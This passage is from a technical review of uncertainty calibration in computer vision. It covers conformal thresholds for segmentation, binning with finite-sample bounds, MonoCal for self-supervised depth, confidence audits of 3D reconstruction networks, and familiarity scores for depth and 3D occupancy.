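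R_c(τ) = (wrong pixels with a score of at most τ) / (all pixels with a score of at most τ)

τ_c = the largest τ for which R_c(τ) ≤ α

The thresholds depend on the predicted class because the true class is unknown when the system is running. The pipeline accepts a pixel only if both of its scores are within their thresholds.

Badjie and colleagues tested three networks on street scenes that they had filmed from bicycles in Lisbon. The table gives the share of pixels accepted and the reported error rate among them, for a target of 1%:

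| Network | Path, accepted | Path, wrong | Obstacle, accepted | Obstacle, wrong | Background, accepted | Background, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 0.5% | 67.2% | 37.4% | 96.2% | 0.4% |
| Mask2Former | 93.4% | 1.3% | 93.3% | 65.0% | 93.6% | 1.1% |
| SegFormer | 99.2% | 98.0% | 89.1% | 0.6% | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The reported error rate met the target in four of the nine cases, narrowly missed it in two, and missed it by a wide margin in the other three. With DINOv2, the pipeline rejected about a third of the obstacle pixels, but 37% of those it kept were wrong.

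However, the largest error rates can't be right as defined. The same paper reports that 84.2% of the pixels DINOv2 labelled as obstacles were correct. Even if the pipeline had accepted every wrong one, at most 23.5% of the accepted pixels could be wrong. For SegFormer, the reported error fell from 98% to 35% when the target was loosened from 1% to 10%, but the accepted share of path pixels rose by less than one point. So few extra pixels couldn't have that effect. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often the pipeline fails, but it also doesn't show that the pipeline controls errors for every class.

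There are also reasons to expect the target to fail. Lowering a threshold doesn't always lower the error rate. If the most certain pixel is wrong and the next 99 are right, accepting only the first gives an error rate of 100%, and accepting all 100 gives 1%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a guarantee for such cases, but the guarantee needs an extra allowance for searching among several thresholds, and a finer search needs more data. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the allowance for general losses shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of independent images. For 50 images that is about 14%, far larger than a 1% target. Badjie and colleagues' threshold formula contains no such allowance.

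Accepting only pixels that pass both thresholds can also push the error rate above the controlled level. Suppose each threshold alone accepts 1,000 pixels, 10 of them wrong, which is an error rate of 1%. If only 500 pixels pass both thresholds and they include the same 10 wrong ones, the error rate rises to 2%.

The dataset also holds less information than 171,098 separate images would, because its frames come from about 95 minutes of video at 30 per second and each adds little to the one before. Results on COCO photographs were weaker. At the 1% target, the pipeline rejected 70–78% of "person" pixels, and 7–9% of those it accepted were still wrong. Badjie and colleagues conclude that users should check the error rates for each class and recalibrate when conditions change.

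### Replacing confidence with an observed frequency

*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, by Bruno Viti and Martin Holler, bounds the calibration error itself. It covers networks that separate a foreground, such as a tumour, from everything else. The correction is simple:

1. Run the network on one set of labelled images and divide the range of its foreground probabilities into bins of equal mass, meaning that each contains the same number of pixels.
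2. Run it on a second set and count how often the pixels in each bin really are foreground.
3. Replace the probability of every new pixel with the observed frequency in its bin.

If the pixels in a bin have an average confidence of 0.8 but only 70% of them are foreground, new pixels in that bin get a probability of 0.7. Bins of equal width would work less well, because networks give most pixels a probability near 0 or 1, so the middle bins would be almost empty.

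Unlike temperature scaling, binning can change the predicted mask, because a bin's frequency may fall on the other side of 0.5. The effect on the Dice score was usually small, but the score fell by 14% on thyroid ultrasound images with 30 bins and by 9% on polyp images with 10 bins.

### The bound

How far a bin's frequency could be from the truth depends on how strongly its labels influence one another. Viti and Holler put the pixels in order, row by row, and describe the influence with a matrix D. The entry D_xy is the most that switching the label of pixel x from background to foreground can change the probability that a later pixel y is foreground, given the labels before x. Three quantities follow for a bin with N pixels:

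- R_x is the sum of row x, the total influence of pixel x on itself and the later pixels in its bin. It is 1 if the pixels are independent.
- v_x is the largest possible variance of the label at x once the earlier labels are known. It is at most 0.25, and near 0 if those labels almost settle the matter.
- R_max is the largest R_x in the bin.

The bound combines them into two numbers:

S = (1/N²) Σ_x v_x R_x²  and  c = R_max / (3N)

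S limits the variance of the bin's frequency, and c allows for the largest effect of a single pixel. If π̂ is the observed frequency and π its expected value, then

P(|π̂ − π| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−(S/c²) η(cε/S)),  where η(x) = 1 + x − √(1 + 2x)

Solving for the margin of error gives a more readable form. With probability at least 1 − α, the error is at most

ε = √(2S ln(2/α)) + c ln(2/α)

For a million independent pixels with v_x = 0.25, this gives ε = 0.0014 at 95% confidence, the same value as Hoeffding's inequality. In the example with 30 × 30 patches, the first pixel in each patch has R_x = 900 and v_x = 0.25, and the other 899 have v_x = 0 because the first one determines them. S is then 0.000225 and ε is 0.042, almost the same value as when each patch is treated as one observation. Earlier bounds of this type left out v_x, which makes them much looser when neighbouring labels nearly determine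 each other.

### Marginal and conditional calibration

The bound gives two guarantees. Under marginal calibration, the stated frequency is within ε of the truth with probability 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets and new pixels. Conditional calibration requires all the bins to be within ε at once. Suppose nine of ten bins are perfect and the tenth is always off by 0.3. If about 90% of new pixels fall in a good bin, the result is marginally calibrated for α = 10%, but it is not conditionally calibrated for any ε below 0.3. "Conditional" here means conditional on the stated confidence, whereas pixelwise conformal calibration is conditional on position.

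To cover all the bins at once, Viti and Holler add up the bins' failure probabilities. With ten bins and a total of 5%, each bin is allowed a 0.5% chance of failure, which widens the margin in the patch example from 0.042 to 0.054.

They say that 50 calibration images are enough for tight guarantees. A rough calculation shows that 50 can be enough, but only if labels depend on each other only over fairly short distances. Fifty images of 256 × 256 pixels, the size they used for medical images, provide about 328,000 pixels for each of ten bins. If the labels formed independent patches of 30 × 30 pixels, all ten bins would be within 0.096 of the truth with 95% probability. With patches of 60 × 60, the margin would be 0.20.

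The experiments covered nine datasets, including tumours, polyps, pets, aerial photographs and a version of Cityscapes with its classes merged into foreground and background. Observed errors were consistent with the new bound, while a bound that treated the pixels as independent was too optimistic. Binning was compared with six other methods, including temperature scaling, and was the only one that kept the error in every bin below 0.1 more than 90% of the time. However, each rate comes from only five random splits of a dataset, so "more than 90%" means all five. A method that succeeds 60% of the time would have an 8% chance of passing five independent tests.

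### How firm the guarantee is

The theorem is exact if D is known. In practice D is unknown, so Viti and Holler estimate it by training a small network to predict each label from the labels immediately before it, using 32 × 32 pixel crops for most datasets. They then fit a curve that falls towards zero with distance. This estimate would hardly reflect influence that spans a whole image, as when a scan is blurred and the segmentation network misses most of a tumour. They also average some quantities for which the theorem needs the worst case. They acknowledge that the resulting guarantee is approximate.

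Getting from the bound to calibration requires two further assumptions. The first is that pixels in the same bin are equally likely to be foreground wherever they are in the image. The rings that Brunekreef and colleagues found are a reason to doubt this. The second is that once a pixel's own bin is known, the bins of other pixels provide no more information about its label. Viti and Holler's test of this second assumption was inconclusive. The assumption seemed to hold for photographs of pets but not for ultrasound images of breast tumours, probably because the surroundings matter more for small tumours. The claim about small calibration sets therefore matters most for a dataset where this assumption looks weakest, since the breast dataset is the smallest of the nine, with 150 images for calibration and testing together.

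The guarantee covers only two classes, and extending it to more is future work. Treating each of the 19 Cityscapes classes in turn as the foreground would need 19 sets of bins, and the corrected probabilities would not necessarily sum to one. As with DBCal's ratio, new images must also come from the same source as the calibration images. If they don't, a larger calibration set makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its error.

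### What a familiarity score could add

All these methods evaluate a new pixel using calibration pixels with similar outputs, so they treat the deer as a person. With q = 0.60, its conformal set contains only "person", the one label with a probability above 0.40. Adding the other 18 labels wouldn't help, since none of them is right. Rejection and deferral rules both miss a confidently labelled deer, and binning gives it the frequency observed for real people.

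Including deer in the calibration images would make the average coverage guarantee valid for scenes with deer, but it would not guarantee coverage on the deer pixels themselves. If 0.3% of pixels are unfamiliar and their prediction sets never contain the correct label, 90.3% coverage on the remaining pixels still gives 90% overall.

Applying the correction of Lee and colleagues to the familiarity scores of labelled photographs kept out of training could guarantee a limit on false alarms. With 50 photographs, the threshold would have to be the 96.9th percentile of those scores to flag at most 5% of familiar pixels on average. With fewer than 19, the method would flag nothing. This would give error-rate scores such as PixOOD's a check on new photographs, which they now lack. The guarantee would not limit the number of missed deer, because even a score that ignored the image could satisfy it.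 Measuring misses requires labelled unfamiliar objects, and the result applies only to objects like those.

One could also bin pixels by both confidence and familiarity. Suppose 96% of pixels with a confidence near 0.98 are correct, but only 70% of the least familiar of these are. The estimate for the deer would then fall from 0.96 to 0.70, still far from the correct value of zero. The 0.70 would also be very uncertain, because the least familiar pixels are rare and may all come from two or three photographs.

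## Calibrating the uncertainty of depth maps, to 2026

A depth network can estimate the deer's distance well or badly, even though no label on the list fits the deer. Because a distance estimate is almost never exactly right, the probability that it is correct would mean little. Many depth networks instead predict a spread σ at each pixel, usually interpreted as a standard deviation in metres. σ is calibrated when it matches the actual spread of the errors. If the errors are Gaussian, about 68% of the pixels with σ = 2 m should be off by less than 2 m, and half by less than 1.35 m.

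### Learning the spread

Kendall and Gal showed that a network can learn σ from ordinary depth labels, without any labels for uncertainty. If ŷ_i is the predicted depth at pixel i and y_i the true depth, the loss over D pixels is

L = (1/D) Σ_i [(y_i − ŷ_i)² / (2σ_i²) + ½ log σ_i²]

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with σ. The second stops the network from escaping that penalty by making σ huge everywhere. Suppose the network predicts 20 m at a pixel whose true depth is 22 m:

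| σ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 m | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 4 m | 0.13 | 1.39 | 1.51 |

The loss is lowest when σ equals the error, 2 m. The error at a new pixel is unknown, so the expected loss is lowest when pixels that look alike get a σ² equal to their mean squared error. If half of them are off by 1 m and half by 3 m, σ² is 5 m² and σ is about 2.2 m. In practice the network outputs log σ², which avoids division by zero. Kendall and Gal's experiments used a version of the loss with absolute errors instead of squared ones.

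This reasoning applies only to pixels like those in training. When Kendall and Gal trained a depth model on Make3D, a set of outdoor scenes, the average learned variance was 0.485 on Make3D test images and 0.461 on indoor photographs. The variance between dropout passes rose from 2.78 to 4.87. They didn't report depth errors for the indoor photographs, so the comparison doesn't show how large either variance should have been.

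### Removing the most uncertain pixels

Many depth networks are self-supervised, meaning they train without depth labels. Training uses the network's depth map to reconstruct a photograph from a second view, and the network learns from the mismatch between the reconstruction and the original. The second view is either a neighbouring video frame or the other photograph in a stereo pair, which comes from a second camera beside the first.

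Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020), in *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, compared eleven ways of estimating a depth network's uncertainty on KITTI, a dataset of German driving scenes. Their test, called sparsification, removes the most uncertain 2% of pixels, computes the error on the rest, and repeats. If the uncertainty is useful, the error falls as pixels are removed. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is the area between this error curve and the one obtained by removing the pixels with the largest errors first, and it is zero for a perfect ranking.

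Suppose three pixels have errors of 4, 2 and 1 m, and σ is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 m. The test removes the pixels with the largest errors first, as it should, so the AUSE is zero even though every error is ten times σ. Like AP and AUROC, AUSE uses only the ranking of the uncertainties, so it doesn't detect when their scale is wrong.

The size of σ is especially hard to trust after self-supervised training, because the usual loss replaces the depth error with the mismatch between photographs. σ then reflects how badly the images match, not a distance in metres. Poggi and colleagues avoided this by training a second network on the first one's depth maps, which gave the best uncertainty ranking when the training images came from video alone.

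In *MonoProb*, Marsal, Chabot and colleagues (2023) proposed measures that do depend on the size of σ, based on the distance between σ and the absolute error at each pixel. These measures favour values of σ that are too small. For example, if the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m, the constant σ with the smallest root-mean-square distance from the absolute errors is 0.80 m.

### MonoCal

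In November 2026, Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, measured the size of σ directly and proposed a correction called MonoCal. Their main measure is the ratio

r = median(|error| / σ) / 0.6745

The constant makes r equal 1 for calibrated Gaussian errors. If r is 2, σ is half as large as it should be. A second version divides the root-mean-square error by the square root of the mean variance, which gives large errors more influence.

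Kim and Huang call the ratio over all pixels the scale, and they call its variation between pixels the shape. They measure the shape by sorting the pixels into 20 equal bins, once by σ and once by true depth, and averaging the gap between each bin's ratio and 1.

On KITTI, every uncertainty estimate tested had the wrong scale, with ratios from about 0.6 to 6. For MonoProb, the ratio was 1.94 overall and more than 3 in the nearest depth range, where a driver has the least time to react. MonoProb's error also wasn't proportional to its σ, rising only 5.5-fold when σ rose tenfold.

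MonoCal corrects the scale with one constant:

1. Compute a second depth map for each of 326 validation images from its stereo pair, using a classical algorithm that matches points between the two photographs.
2. Rescale this map so that it agrees with the network's depth on a typical pixel.
3. Compute r with the difference between the two maps in place of the unknown error.
4. Multiply every σ by the result.

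The stereo depth can be wrong at individual pixels, as long as its difference from the network's depth is typically as large, relative to σ, as the network's true error. For 16 of 17 uncertainty estimates on KITTI, the constant from stereo was within a factor of 1.08 of the one fitted to lidar measurements. After calibration, the system needs only one camera.

No constant can correct the shape, so MonoCal also retrains σ. It adds a loss term with the same form as Kendall and Gal's, but with the depth d₂ from a second self-supervised network in place of the true depth:

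L_σ = mean over pixels of [(μ − d₂)² / (2σ²) + log σ]

Here μ is the first network's depth. This term adjusts only σ, while a separate term trains the depth. If the networks predict 10 m and 12 m at one pixel and 30 m and 30.5 m at another, the term pushes σ towards 2 m at the first pixel and 0.5 m at the second. The second network has a different design, which should make shared mistakes less common. The two networks' depths are still closer to each other than either is to lidar, so the retrained σ is too small until the stereo constant enlarges it.

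The table shows results on the KITTI test images. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and lower is better in the other columns. The error across depths is measured after applying the best possible constant, so it includes only the error that a constant cannot remove.

| Uncertainty | Ratio, median | Ratio, root-mean-square | Error across σ | Error across depths | AUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoProb | 1.94 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 0.194 | 0.034 |
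| With constant from lidar | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.194 | 0.034 |
| With constant from stereo | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.194 | 0.034 |
| Full MonoCal | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.025 |

The stereo constant appears to beat the lidar constant only because the validation and test images differ. The lidar constant is exact on the validation images by construction. Retraining produced a more impressive improvement in shape. It cut both shape errors to about a quarter of what any single constant achieved, brought the ratio in the nearest range to 0.96, and left depth accuracy unchanged.

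The root-mean-square ratio is less favourable. It is 0.70, so full MonoCal's σ is about 1.4 times too large by this measure, a worse result than either constant gave. Kim and Huang note that this version of the ratio is what a downstream system that assumes Gaussian errors would observe, though a few very large errors can make it unreliable.

The lidar row also uses labels in only the simplest way. Without retraining, a table with a separate constant for each combination of σ and depth matched MonoCal's error across σ, at 0.077, and reduced the error across depths to 0.089. Combined with a version of MonoProb retrained on its own depth maps, such a table performed about as well as MonoCal on KITTI but transferred less well to two other driving datasets, Argoverse 1 and DrivingStereo.

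After Kim and Huang measured a new stereo constant for each of those datasets, MonoCal's σ still had lower shape errors than MonoProb's σ with a lidar constant. The stereo constant was less accurate there, probably because stereo matching makes more mistakes on those datasets. nuScenes has no stereo pairs, so they had to reuse the KITTI constant, and MonoProb's ratio was 1.4. Retraining also clearly helped two of three other depth networks, while the third had little shape error to correct.

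All these figures leave out errors in the overall scale of the scene, because the evaluation uses lidar to rescale each predicted depth map, and σ with it, before computing errors. This is standard practice for self-supervised networks, but a car without lidar would also be exposed to scale errors.

### The same fault in 3D reconstruction

Overconfidence is not peculiar to self-supervised training. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, examined seven networks that compute a 3D point and a confidence for every pixel. Training uses the confidence C as a weight on the error e:

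L = Σ_i (C_i e_i − α log C_i)

For pixels with the same confidence, this loss is lowest when C equals α divided by their mean error, so α/C can serve as a predicted error. Over 168 combinations of network, dataset and output, the confidence nearly always ranked errors better than chance, but in the median case the predicted error was wrong by a factor of 2.4. It was usually too small, especially where the network was most confident.

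Deng and colleagues trained a new confidence output for one network until it was calibrated on its training images, but it was still overconfident on others, so longer training would not solve the problem. Their correction raises the predicted error to a fitted power and multiplies it by a constant. This preserves the ranking and, unlike a constant alone, can correct the trend across confidence levels. It reduced the median factor to 1.11 on new scenes from the same dataset, and to 1.35 when the constants came from other datasets. Even within one dataset, only about a third of new scenes had close to the stated share of errors inside their intervals.

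That limit applies to MonoCal, which also uses one constant for a whole dataset. *UfM* (2026) describes a more local adjustment for video that increases a pixel's uncertainty where depth estimates from different views disagree.

### Unfamiliar images in depth estimation

None of these calibration tests includes labelled unfamiliar objects. MonoCal could fail on such an object if both networks made the same mistake, as an ensemble could in segmentation.

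Work on detecting unfamiliar content in depth estimation has mostly scored whole images. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) trained a depth network with an evidential output and compared the entropy of its predictions on familiar and unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis, 2023) trained a second network to reconstruct the photograph from the features of a fixed, already trained depth network, then averaged the reconstruction error over the pixels.

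The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing other images from KITTI images, using a self-supervised network trained on KITTI. The mirror-image score is the difference between the depth maps for a photograph and its reflection.

| Score | Synthetic streets | Indian streets | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned variance | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Dropout | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Mirror image | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
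| Reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Learned variance was worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar images on all three sets, tending to give them the smaller σ. Dropout did little better, which casts doubt on Kendall and Gal's hope that it would identify unfamiliar inputs. However, the networks and datasets differ, and dropout reached 0.88 with another depth network trained on indoor scenes.

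Reconstruction did very well, but Hornauer and colleagues explain that their second network reproduced the outlines of unfamiliar images and got the colours wrong. A score that depends on unusual colours may detect a synthetic street but miss a brown deer on an ordinary road. Testing this would require per-pixel labels.

### Familiarity scores for 3D occupancy

3D occupancy prediction divides the space around a car into small cubes called voxels and predicts which are occupied and by what. Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025), in *OCCUQ*, applied the feature density used in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty to voxels. Because they had no voxel labels for unfamiliar objects, they corrupted camera images with effects such as fog, snow and motion blur.

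When the corruption affected the whole scene, the average density separated corrupted scenes from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for an ensemble of five networks that took almost five times as long to run. When only the front camera was corrupted and the score had to find the affected region, the AUROC fell to 0.58 and the FPR95 was 94%. The density could therefore detect corruption in a scene but could hardly locate it. The test covered new conditions but not unknown objects.

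In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) introduced voxel labels for unknown objects. They used an image generator to add 26 kinds of object to street photographs and estimated where each object would be in 3D. This gave two test sets of 500 images, VAA-KITTI and VAA-KITTI-360. A third, VAA-STU, has real objects but comes from only two recordings. Their method, OccOoD, scores a voxel by the entropy of its class probabilities or by how far its logits are from the average for its predicted class.

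In a later paper, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ProOOD*, compared each voxel's features with two prototypes of its predicted class, one from the training data and one from the current scene. They also compared its logits with the class average in the scene, and used the largest of the three differences. AP here allows for errors in position by enlarging the labelled objects by 0.8 or 1.2 m:

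| Test set | Method | AP, 0.8 m | AP, 1.2 m | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA-KITTI | OccOoD | 10.80 | 23.42 | 0.62 |
| VAA-KITTI | ProOOD | 27.86 | 62.65 | 0.64 |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | OccOoD | 14.26 | 54.35 | 0.48 |
| VAA-KITTI-360 | ProOOD | 14.56 | 57.50 | 0.47 |
| VAA-STU | OccOoD | 3.05 | 11.39 | 0.65 |
| VAA-STU | ProOOD | 7.98 | 24.21 | 0.62 |

On VAA-KITTI, ProOOD more than doubled the AP, though the 2025 paper had reported a higher AP for OccOoD, 31.83 at 1.2 m. The AUROC hardly changed, so the gain was mainly among the voxels ranked as most unusual. On VAA-KITTI-360, both methods ranked voxels slightly worse than chance overall. Enlarging the labelled objects also raises the AP that random scores would get.

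Validation is therefore much weaker than in segmentation, where the best methods exceed an AP of 90 on real photographs with hidden labels. The same ProOOD score can also mean different things in different scenes, because the method rescales each of its three differences to run from 0 to 1 within every scene. As a result, at least one voxel gets the maximum score even on an ordinary, empty street.
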